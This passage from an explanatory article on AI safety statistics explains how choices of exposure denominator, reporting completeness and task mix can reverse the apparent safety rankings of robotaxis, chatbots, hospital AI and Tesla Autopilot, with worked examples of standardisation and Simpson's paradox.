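| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
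| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

IIHS's news release gives the Austin difference as 4%, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Among the other three cities, San Francisco differs from Phoenix and Los Angeles on reportable crashes but is nearly the same on injury crashes.

Local reporting habits may explain part of this. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, which would make sense if fewer minor crashes were reported to police in San Francisco. Arizona's $300 reporting threshold should also add more minor crashes to Phoenix's files, which raises the human crash rate there and makes Waymo look better by comparison. But the injury columns include only 14 Waymo crashes in total, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

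Injury counts are also flawed because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust the injury rate for this because nobody publishes Waymo's mileage with and without passengers.

Jang worked around the missing mileage by comparing how often crashes caused an injury. Someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. For robotaxis carrying passengers, the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injuries, but this does not mean that Waymo's advantage in injuries per mile shrinks by 42%. The adjustment is imperfect, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

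Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A city that wants to know how many people robotaxis injure per mile should include empty cars, because putting fewer people at risk is a benefit. Teoh and colleagues point out that extra robotaxi traffic could cancel that benefit. Someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi should look at the cars with passengers.

Jang applied five reportability thresholds, which kept between 12% and 36% of the 828 incidents, and trusted only the two differences that appeared under all five. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was at most about half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller for driverless cars. The turning result is somewhat weaker because the language model's classification of those crashes cannot be confirmed from NHTSA's coded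 fields. Neither result shows whether robotaxis crash more or less often overall.

Few researchers could keep up this kind of work, which Teoh and colleagues themselves call unsustainable. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. IIHS (2026) wrote to the agency asking for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, standard codes for damage and an end to fully redacted descriptions. NHTSA left the order unchanged and replied that it serves as an early warning of defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency will, however, consider ways to present the data more helpfully.

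### Incidents found through the news

Outside driving, analysts seldom have mandatory incident reports to work with. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies do not fill the gap voluntarily because a frank written account of harm is exactly what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". An outsider comparing two chatbots will therefore probably have to rely on press coverage.

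Abraham and colleagues tested whether press coverage can stand in for mandatory reports. They sorted each month of autonomous-vehicle incidents into one of six phases, such as rare, rapidly expanding or persistently high. They did this once with the AI Incident Database and once with California's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

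κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shifting the monthly counts by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation, so slow reporting does not explain the result. The database also missed three of the five change points in California's series.

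The test is somewhat harsher than it needed to be. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the two could have agreed in at most 39 months, and they agreed in 13. The comparison also did not match the scope of the two sources. The database's series included Tesla cars under human supervision and crashes in other states, while California's files cover companies testing autonomous cars in the state. Matching the scope would make the test fairer, but a source that records so few incidents would still be a weak measure of trends.

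Press reports were more useful when people read them. After excluding the Tesla cases and states other than California, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Cruise began expanding in California and when it left the market. These dates help an analyst work out which companies were operating and when, but they do not provide a crash rate.

### How good logging can make a safer product look worse

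Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers only mortgage questions, and its staff read every conversation. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, learns of bad answers mainly through complaints.

| | Bank's chatbot | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 1,000 |
| True rate per 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Share recorded | 95% | 5% |
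| Recorded incidents | 19 | 50 |
| Recorded rate per 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The bank's chatbot has one-fifth as many incidents per conversation as the other system, but its recorded rate is almost four times as high because the bank records 19 times as large a share of its incidents. The ranking reverses whenever the difference in recording is larger than the difference in safety.

NHTSA warns of the same effect among car manufacturers, some of which learn of crashes only from owners. Federal rules require a company to report a crash only after it receives notice of it, so a manufacturer that learns of few crashes can report few and still comply. Dividing by mileage would not correct this, because the unreported crashes would still be left out of the count.

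Raising the severity floor helps if both sides hear about nearly all the worst cases. Suppose 2 of the bank's harmful answers and 100 of the general-purpose chatbot's cost a customer more than $10,000. Customers complain about losses of that size, so the bank records both of its cases and the other maker records 80. The recorded rates are now 0.02 and 0.08 per 1,000, which rank the products correctly, although two incidents are very few to rely on.

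A better solution is to apply the bank's method of review to a random sample of the other product's conversations. If the same reviewers read 20,000 of them, they should find about 19 of the 20 harmful answers that a sample of that size would contain on average. That gives a rate of 0.95 per 1,000, compared with the bank's 0.19, and recovers the fivefold difference. The maker would have to give the reviewers access to the conversations.

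## Choosing a measure of exposure

Even when two companies count the same kind of incident, the ranking can depend on what the analyst divides the counts by. Suppose a companion app and a general-purpose assistant each count their harmful answers to users in distress over one week. The companion app has 300 incidents among 1 million users, who hold 60 million conversations. The assistant has 1,000 incidents among 10 million users, who hold 100 million conversations. The companion app has the higher rate per 100,000 users (30 incidents, against 10 for the assistant) but the lower rate per 100,000 conversations (0.5, against 1.0).

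The companion app is three times as dangerous by one measure and half as dangerous by the other. Both calculations are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

incidents per user = incidents per conversation × conversations per user

The companion app's users hold 60 conversations each, while the assistant's hold 10. Six times the use outweighs half the rate per conversation.

Other units of exposure change the gap again. Suppose the companion app's conversations average 40 messages and the assistant's average 5, and users are in distress in 0.2% of the companion app's conversations and 0.1% of the assistant's.

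| Incidents per... | Companion app | Assistant | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users | 30 | 10 | Companion app, 3 times |
| 100,000 conversations | 0.5 | 1.0 | Assistant, 2 times |
| 100 million messages | 12.5 | 200 | Assistant, 16 times |
| 1,000 conversations with a user in distress | 2.5 | 10 | Assistant, 4 times |

A user in distress is four times as likely to get a harmful answer from the assistant as from the companion app. The companion app's average user is still at greater risk, because its users have conversations while in distress 12 times as often as the assistant's users do.

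### What each unit assumes

Dividing the number of incidents by a unit of exposure is fair if doubling the number of units, with everything else unchanged, would double the expected number of incidents. No common unit meets that condition exactly, and each one favours certain products.

| Unit | Assumption | Products that look safer than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Every mile carries the same risk | Cars that cover long distances on easy roads |
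| Hours | Every hour carries the same risk | Cars that move slowly or sit in traffic |
| Trips | Length doesn't matter | Services with short trips |
| Users | Amount of use doesn't matter | Products people use rarely |
| User-weeks | A light week is as risky as a heavy one | Products people open briefly every week |
| Conversations | Each conversation is a fresh, equal risk | Products with many short or repeated chats |
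| Messages | Every message carries the same risk | Products that encourage long chats |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) | Risk grows with the amount of text | Wordy models and those that reason at length |
| Agent tasks | All tasks are equally risky | Agents that do small jobs or split up large ones |
| Opportunities for the specific harm | All opportunities are equally difficult | Products whose at-risk cases are mild |

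A difference in speed alone can reverse the safety ranking of two car fleets when exposure is measured in hours instead of miles. If a city fleet averages 15 mph and has 3 crashes per million miles, it has 4.5 crashes per 100,000 hours. A freeway fleet that averages 45 mph and has 1.5 crashes per million miles has 6.75 per 100,000 hours.

For chatbots, the weakest assumption is probably that each conversation carries a separate risk. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people in several widely reported suicides had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. If harm builds up over a long relationship, a rate per conversation or per message divides one person's injury by a very large number. User-weeks suit that kind of harm better, although they count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

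Tokens are a poor unit for comparing products. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginal gain in performance, while more efficient models use fewer. Google's token totals are also high because it runs AI on every search query. Tokens also differ between companies, so equal counts may not mean equal use.

A product's design can also inflate the denominator of its incident rate. Suppose the companion app starts greeting its users, which adds 60 million harmless conversations a week. The app still has 300 incidents, but its rate per conversation falls by half, to 0.25 per 100,000. Splitting a coding job into 20 recorded tasks lowers an AI agent's rate per task in the same way.

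### Matching the unit to the question

The unit should depend on who bears the harm and what the decision would change. A parent deciding whether a teenager should have the companion app needs the risk per user-week, because allowing it adds a user and all of that user's later use. A company choosing between two products to answer a fixed number of customer questions needs the rate per conversation, provided both products would get the same questions. An engineer asking which system handles distress better needs the rate per conversation with a user in distress.

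The number of users is the wrong denominator when an AI system harms people other than its users. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. That measures adoption by employers, but discrimination harms applicants. A useful rate would need the number of individual hiring decisions that AI influences, which nobody knows. To estimate how many people are at risk from voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter such scams.

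Exposure is harder to measure for deepfakes because they harm people in several ways. Santoro lists three possible denominators: the synthetic files people generate, the people who see them, and the settings in which they could do damage. A fake sexual image harms the person whose face it shows whether ten people see it or ten thousand, though probably not equally. An election fake does little harm without an audience, so the number of viewers seems a more useful denominator there.

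For robotaxis, a city may care about crashes per mile of passenger travel, because empty cars add traffic without carrying anyone. Nobody publishes Waymo's empty mileage. If it were 40% of the total, the company's 1.28 reportable crashes per million vehicle miles would become 2.1 per million miles with a rider on board, still about half the human rate of 4.06. The two rates would be equal if empty miles reached 68% of the total, assuming each trip with a rider replaces a private car trip of the same length.

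### Three denominators in one hospital

Healthcare has no agreed unit, although hospitals already record adverse events. Santoro describes three candidates:

- Model outputs include every prediction, risk score or alert, even those no clinician sees. One hospital stay can generate hundreds.
- AI-assisted decisions are documented cases in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
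- Patient encounters involving AI include every encounter in which an AI system is active, however small its part.

In an invented example, hospital A runs monitoring software in the background, while hospital B uses AI mainly to advise doctors. The choice of exposure measure can change which hospital looks safer.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
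| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Model outputs | 3,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Adverse outcomes | 30 | 40 |
| Per 1,000 encounters | 3 | 4 |
| Per 1,000 decisions | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Per million outputs | 10 | 800 |

Hospital A looks safer than hospital B per encounter, less safe per decision, and 80 times as safe per output. A's software produces most of its outputs in the background, where no one sees them, so the per-output ratio mainly reflects how often the software produces a score.

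Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. Counting by outputs presumably puts the focus on the model's developer, counting by decisions on the clinician and the tool together, and counting by encounters on the hospital. Encounters are the natural unit for comparing what happens to patients, because patients bear the harm. Decisions are better for judging the AI's advice, because they leave out encounters in which the AI played a trivial part.

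Encounters are also the easiest to estimate from existing records. Most electronic health records do not flag decisions that involved AI, though better logging could fix that. Tracing harm to a particular output would take more documentation than current hospital systems support. As of April 2026, according to Santoro, no major regulator had set out a method for turning counts of AI-related harm in healthcare into rates.

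None of the three rates shows that AI caused the harm, because some of these patients would have come to harm anyway. Santoro points out that establishing the cause would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

### Does driving have a denominator?

Santoro considers autonomous vehicles the one field of AI that has largely avoided the problem. He says mandatory reporting lets regulators see both crashes and mileage, so they can compare crash rates across companies, places and periods.

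Driving has a widely accepted unit of exposure, the mile, but the mileage is often missing. IIHS explains that US companies must report crashes to the federal government but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Of the 159 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Waymo's figures exclude miles driven with a supervisor at the wheel, so the researchers also had to exclude the 25 Waymo crashes that happened under supervision. They could calculate a rate from only 64 of the 159 crashes, or 40%.

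Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with separate figures for five areas, but some questions require more detail. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars perform worse at night or do more of their driving then.

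State data fill part of the gap. Lin and colleagues write that California has required companies to report the miles they drive when testing autonomous vehicles, but has applied different requirements to commercial service. A company's best-documented miles could therefore be its test miles, and it might not publish the miles it drives with passengers.

### Using struck cars in place of mileage

Crash records can sometimes stand in for missing mileage. In a rear-end collision, one car runs into another. A method called quasi-induced exposure treats the struck cars as a sample of the traffic, on the reasoning that a car that drives twice as much will be in front of a careless driver twice as often. The analyst then calculates, for each group of cars:

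striking-to-struck ratio = crashes as the striking car ÷ crashes as the struck car

For human drivers the ratio is 1, because a collision between two of them adds one striking car and one struck car. Jang estimates 0.121 for driverless cars, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The cars ran into someone about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them. The estimate covers every company that reports crashes, including those that publish no mileage. Excluding the company that dominates the data raises the estimate to 0.143 and widens the interval to between 0 and 0.45.

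Jang based the ratio on the coded point of contact, which showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. A language model that read the companies' crash descriptions classified only 7 of those 26 the same way. Using the model's answers would have made the automated cars look even better.

The method fails if something other than mileage affects how often a group's cars get hit. The following identity, in which every term compares automated cars with human drivers, shows how much that matters:

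relative striking rate per mile = relative striking-to-struck ratio × relative struck rate per mile

Quasi-induced exposure assumes that the last term is 1. If automated cars brake abruptly and other drivers hit them twice as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars, the true striking rate of automated cars is 0.24 times the human rate instead of 0.12. The whole difference would disappear only if automated cars were struck about eight times as often per mile as human-driven cars.

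Jang looked for this bias by checking what share of cars were stationary at impact in rear-end crashes. The share was 52% for automated cars and 65% for human-driven ones, so Jang found no sign that automated cars get hit more because they stop unusually often. But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and the check would miss those crashes.

Waymo's published mileage allows a more direct test. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, Waymo's driverless cars struck the other vehicle in 2 and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, other drivers hit them 0.60 times as often as they hit human-driven cars, the opposite of what the braking theory predicts. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.60 gives 0.09, the relative striking rate the researchers found directly from mileage. The shortcut therefore slightly understates Waymo's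 advantage here. The evidence is thin, since there were only two striking crashes and the interval for the 0.60 runs from 0.35 to 1.03.

Even when the assumption holds, the ratio covers only rear-end crashes and does not measure how often a car hits pedestrians or runs off the road. It has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, because a harmful answer does not involve a second chatbot that was there by chance.

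### Usage indices

Where no incident record contains a clue to exposure, analysts can combine several public signs of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does this for frontier AI from 2023 to 2025. Its usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the tokens that models process, and businesses' spending on direct access to models, which gets double weight. Its incident index averages four series:

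- entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and child-safety reports
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-safety reports
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI

Most series are scaled to equal 1 in 2023, so the indices show growth rather than a rate of harm. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by 80%.

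The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 possible ways of leaving out one or two series. Leaving out any one series gave a final ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The ratio rose only when the index lost both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures. The rise was partly due to incomplete company data for 2023, but it also means that the result depends heavily on public reports and court filings.

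Those sources may lag behind usage for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fading press interest and the delay before people sue. Leaving out one series at a time cannot reveal a bias that several series share.

The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year, but the one comparison that uses a single company's data shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5%. OpenAI's figures include harms that it prevented, and it may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

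The paper acknowledges that three annual figures cannot establish a statistical trend, that its usage data mostly describe consumers, and that its incident index mixes actual harm with blocked misuse and unproven legal claims. It concludes only that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. An industry-wide index also cannot rank two products. Ranking them would require using the same proxy for both, and that proxy would need to have the same relation to real use in each. Dividing by monthly users, for example, would repeat the problem with the companion app and the assistant.

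Mengesha and colleagues suggest how to decide when an estimate of exposure is too weak to use. They prefer direct measurement, then a combination of proxies, then a range estimated by experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, they advise giving no estimate. The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

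Much smaller errors can still hide a difference between products. Suppose an analyst knows the number of conversations on the companion app and on the assistant only to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the ratio of the two rates is uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. Errors in the conversation counts alone could then explain the twofold difference per conversation.

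### Which rules require exposure data

Most reporting laws ask for incidents without asking how much people used the system. California's new driving rules are the main exception.

| Rule | What companies must report | Usage figures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes involving Level 2 or higher automation | No | Since 2021, with current thresholds since June 2025 |
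| California driving rules | Collisions, system failures and other events, depending on the permit | Yes, miles travelled | Adopted April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No | August 2026 on the timetable of April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few frontier developers | No | In force by May 2026 |
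| New York RAISE Act | The same narrow classes of event, also at a few frontier developers | No | From 2027 |

Under the federal order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them, and the rest by the middle of the following month. Since the 2025 amendment, they no longer have to file a report for months without a crash, so a month with no filing can mean that a company drove safely or that it did not drive. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give researchers another chance to ask for mileage.

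California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's mileage requirement. An earlier DMV outline of the rules covered miles in both testing and deployment, which would close the reporting gap between them. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the exact duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Even full compliance would supply mileage only for California.

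The EU's start date is less certain than it appears in the table. Santoro gave August 2026 for incident reporting, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Readers relying on Article 73 may need to check the date now in force.

Article 72 of the same Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing relevant data, which could include usage. Mengesha and colleagues found that the Act sets no method for this analysis. They add that incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. An outsider could therefore lack both the incident count and the exposure.

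Companies may be unable to supply exposure data later if they did not record it at the time. Lin and colleagues advise deciding before deployment what exposure data a future evaluation will need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers work with model providers to track how much AI each policyholder uses. Those figures could help insurers set premiums, but other people could use them to compare products only if the insurers or their customers agreed to publish them.

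## Adjusting for different mixes of tasks, users and places

Two companies can count the same kind of incident and divide by the same unit of exposure, yet still publish rates that rank the safety of their products wrongly, because one product does easier work. Suppose a broad system, B, accepts any task, while a narrow system, N, accepts mostly easy ones. Each has completed a million tasks, and rates are given as incidents per 100,000 tasks.

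| | Easy tasks | Incidents | Easy rate | Hard tasks | Incidents | Hard rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system N | 900,000 | 72 | 8 | 100,000 | 70 | 70 | 14.2 |
| Broad system B | 200,000 | 10 | 5 | 800,000 | 400 | 50 | 41 |

N's overall rate is about a third of B's, even though N has the higher rate on both easy and hard tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because hard tasks go wrong roughly ten times as often as easy ones with either system and make up 80% of B's work but 10% of N's.

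The reversal depends on how much the two mixes differ. If hard tasks fell to 20% of B's work, B's overall rate would drop to 14, just below N's, and the reversal would disappear even though neither system had changed. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, show that a reversal can appear and disappear indefinitely as data accumulate. Two products whose users keep changing could therefore swap ranks from one quarterly report to the next.

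Such reversals also happen in real data. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared the share of confirmed cases in China and Italy that ended in death early in the pandemic. Italy had the lower share in every age group but the higher share overall, because most of its patients were 60 or older, while most of China's were between 30 and 59.

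An average can also hide a problem without reversing a trend. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but splitting them by context showed that fairness deteriorated significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper links this to Simpson's paradox, although Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's definition requires the effect to have the same direction in every stratum.

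### Giving both systems the same mix

Direct standardisation calculates what each system's overall rate would be if both had the same mix of tasks:

directly standardised rate = Σ (stratum's share of the chosen mix × system's rate in that stratum)

On B's mix, N's rate is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 70 = 57.6, while B's stays at 41. On N's mix, B's rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5, while N's stays at 14.2. N's rate is higher on both mixes, by 40% on B's and 49% on its own. The percentages differ because N is 60% worse than B on easy tasks and 40% worse on hard ones.

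The figure of 57.6 is hypothetical. It assumes that N would still have 70 incidents per 100,000 hard tasks if it did eight times as many of them.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to the actuary Neison, who apparently worked it out over Christmas 1843. He was objecting to a comparison of English districts by average age at death, which ignored how many young and old people lived in each.

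Keiding and Clayton also describe a formula, published by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa in 1955, that splits the gap between two overall rates into two parts:

difference in overall rates = Σ (difference in stratum rates × average share) + Σ (difference in shares × average stratum rate)

N's overall rate is 26.8 below B's. The first sum, 3 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.45 = 10.65, is how much N's worse performance raises its rate relative to B's. The second, 0.7 × 6.5 − 0.7 × 60 = −37.45, is the effect of N's easier work. The total alone doesn't show that the two effects have opposite signs.

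Direct standardisation requires each system's incidents by stratum, which companies seldom publish. Indirect standardisation gets by with the system's total incidents, its exposure by stratum and a set of reference rates from elsewhere:

expected incidents = Σ (system's exposure in stratum × reference rate in stratum)

standardised incident ratio = observed incidents ÷ expected incidents

Suppose N's maker disclosed only N's task mix and its total of 142 incidents. At B's rates, N would have had 45 incidents on its easy tasks and 50 on its hard ones, or 95 in total, so the ratio of actual to expected incidents is 142 ÷ 95 = 1.49. Multiplying this ratio by B's overall rate of 41 gives N an indirectly standardised rate of 61.3. This is higher than the 57.6 from the direct method because the ratio reflects N's own mix, which includes many easy tasks, and N compares worst with B on those.

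Indirect ratios are suitable for comparing one system with the reference, but not for ranking several systems. Two systems could both have 10 incidents per 100,000 easy tasks and 50 per 100,000 hard ones. With B's rates as the reference, the one with N's mix of tasks gets a ratio of 1.47 and the one with B's mix gets 1.02. A ranking by these ratios would put one system far above the other even though their rates are identical for each type of task. The statistician Yule pointed out this fault in 1934 and called the indirect approach "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

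### When each system wins somewhere

In the example so far, any mix of tasks gives the same winner. Now suppose N's maker improves its handling of easy tasks, so that its easy rate falls from 8 to 2. N is now better than B on easy tasks (2 against 5) and still worse on hard ones (70 against 50). If h is the share of hard tasks, the standardised rates are:

N: 2 + 68h

B: 5 + 45h

The adjusted incident rates of systems N and B are equal when about 13% of tasks are hard. N has the lower rate on its own mix of tasks, at 8.8 against 9.5, and B has the lower rate on its own mix, at 41 against 56.4. Each company could therefore publish an honest, fully adjusted comparison that favors its own system.

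No statistical rule determines which mix is correct. According to Keiding and Clayton, Pearson and Tocher complained in 1915 that different standard populations lead to different answers and that people can usually object to any of them. The right mix depends on the decision being made. A firm that expects 5% of its tasks to be hard should prefer N (a rate of 5.4 against 7.25), and one that expects 30% should prefer B (18.5 against 22.4). If the second firm can tell easy tasks from hard ones in advance, it would do better still to send the easy ones to N and the hard ones to B, for a rate of 16.4. Readers can see that option only from the separate stratum rates, which is a good reason to publish them next to any adjusted total.

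### Tesla's Autopilot, 2018 to 2021

In the first years of its quarterly safety reports, Tesla gave separate crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examines 11 quarters of these reports, from July 2018 to March 2021. The body of the paper classes Autopilot as SAE Level 2 and the active safety features as Level 1, but the abstract puts each one level higher.

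Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower, but owners used Autopilot mainly on fast roads, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves.

Tesla published no crash rates by road type, so Goodall took them from a national study that had recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Its drivers had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, counting those that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. If crash risk depended on the road alone, the two Tesla groups would have had these rates:

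Autopilot's mix: 0.93 × 386 + 0.07 × 776 = 413

Comparison mix: 0.30 × 386 + 0.70 × 776 = 659

The first rate is 37% lower than the second, so the choice of roads accounts for most of the 43% difference. Dividing the observed ratio of 0.57 by the predicted 0.63 adjusts for roads and gives Autopilot a crash rate about 9% lower. Goodall adjusted each quarter separately to the national mix of roads, averaged the results, and found a rate 10% lower.

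The quarterly results vary widely around that average. After the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was 32% lower than the comparison rate in the first quarter of 2020 but 9% higher in the last quarter of 2019, and it was also higher in the second quarter of 2019. Tesla did not publish the number of crashes behind each rate, so readers cannot tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

The adjustment also depends on which crashes the analyst uses to compare roads. Applying the same calculation to the narrower crash categories in Goodall's data gives very different results. Rates are per 100 million miles.

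| Crashes used to compare roads | Freeways | Other roads | Road mix alone predicts | Remaining difference for Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or police-reportable | 386 | 776 | 37% lower | 9% lower |
| Severe only | 160 | 293 | 33% lower | 15% lower |
| Air bag deployed | 29 | 26 | 7% higher | 47% lower |

Goodall chose the first, broader category as the closest to Tesla's definition, which covers crashes that set off an air bag or another active restraint. There is some reason to doubt this match. Tesla's comparison cars had about 49 crashes per 100 million miles, much closer to the national study's rate of 27 for air bag crashes than to its rate of 668 for the category Goodall chose. But a rate of 27 implies that the study recorded only about nine air bag crashes, far too few to compare two kinds of road. Road type clearly can account for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage,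 but how much remains is uncertain.

Goodall applied the same ratio between road types to both groups, so the method cannot show whether Autopilot did better on freeways and worse elsewhere. The method is also limited by the MIT data, which came largely from the Boston area and treated every road with a speed limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. A Boston study of Cadillac's similar system found even higher freeway use (99%), which gives some support to the 93% figure for Autopilot.

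Goodall also adjusted for age, since Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and drivers of that age crash less than the youngest and oldest drivers. Adjusting the age mix to match that of US licensed drivers raised the crash rates by about 11%. This matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but it has little effect on the comparison between the two Tesla groups because Goodall used the same survey of owners for both.

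*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares Tesla's past figures before and after the company revised them in January 2023. Tesla had corrected some errors, such as double counting, and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. For the first quarter of 2021, the revision lowered Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 21.6 crashes per 100 million miles and raised the comparison rate from 48.8 to 101.6. Autopilot's unadjusted advantage grew from 51% to 79%, mainly because Tesla had changed the comparison group.

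The new comparison rate was almost the same as the old rate for cars driven without active safety features. This surprised Goodall, since Tesla's cars switch on emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. The 43% therefore applies to a comparison that Tesla no longer publishes, between software versions that are now several years old.

### Regression and weighting

Strata multiply quickly. Five road types, four kinds of weather, four times of day and ten cities make 800 combinations, many of them with no incidents or no miles. Keiding and Clayton describe how researchers turned from standardisation to regression as computers made it practical. For incident counts, a simple model is:

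log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × (system is N) + c × (task is hard)

The model estimates how much the system and the difficulty of the task each multiply the rate. Fitted to the original table, it estimates that N's rate is about 1.4 times B's at equal difficulty. It can include many more variables than a table can, because it assumes that their effects multiply together instead of estimating a separate rate for every combination.

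That assumption can hide a finding. In the version where N's rate on easy tasks is 2, the same model puts N's rate at about 1.27 times B's, even though its rate on those tasks is 60% lower than B's. Most of the incidents involve hard tasks, so these dominate the estimate. An analyst who thinks to add a term that lets N's effect differ between easy and hard tasks would avoid the problem.

Weighting takes another approach, which is to count each task more or less heavily until the record has the desired mix:

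weight = share of the stratum in the desired mix ÷ share of the stratum in the observed mix

To give N the same mix as B, an analyst counts each easy task as 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 of a task and each hard task as 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 tasks. N's 72 easy incidents become 16 and its 70 hard ones become 560, for a total of 576 in a million tasks, or 57.6 per 100,000, the same rate that direct standardisation gives. With many variables, the analyst can use a model to estimate how likely each task was to go to one system or the other, and weight the task by the inverse of that probability.

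Large weights make the result fragile, since each extra incident on a hard task counts as eight. Weighting also has two requirements, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out for testing predictive models. The observed record must contain every group in the desired mix, and the relation between circumstances and outcomes within each group must stay the same. Weighting alone therefore cannot extend a record to a use nobody has observed, because there is no data on that use to weight.

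### What the strata leave out

Adjusting for one variable can still give the wrong answer if another matters more. Keiding and Clayton retell an example that the Danish economist Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors under study died. If they had died at the same rates as Danish men of the same ages, 301 would have died, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, so the doctors looked healthier than men of the same ages in the same type of place.

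Westergaard advised subdividing the data until further divisions no longer changed the result. This is still a useful check, although it can detect only recorded differences.

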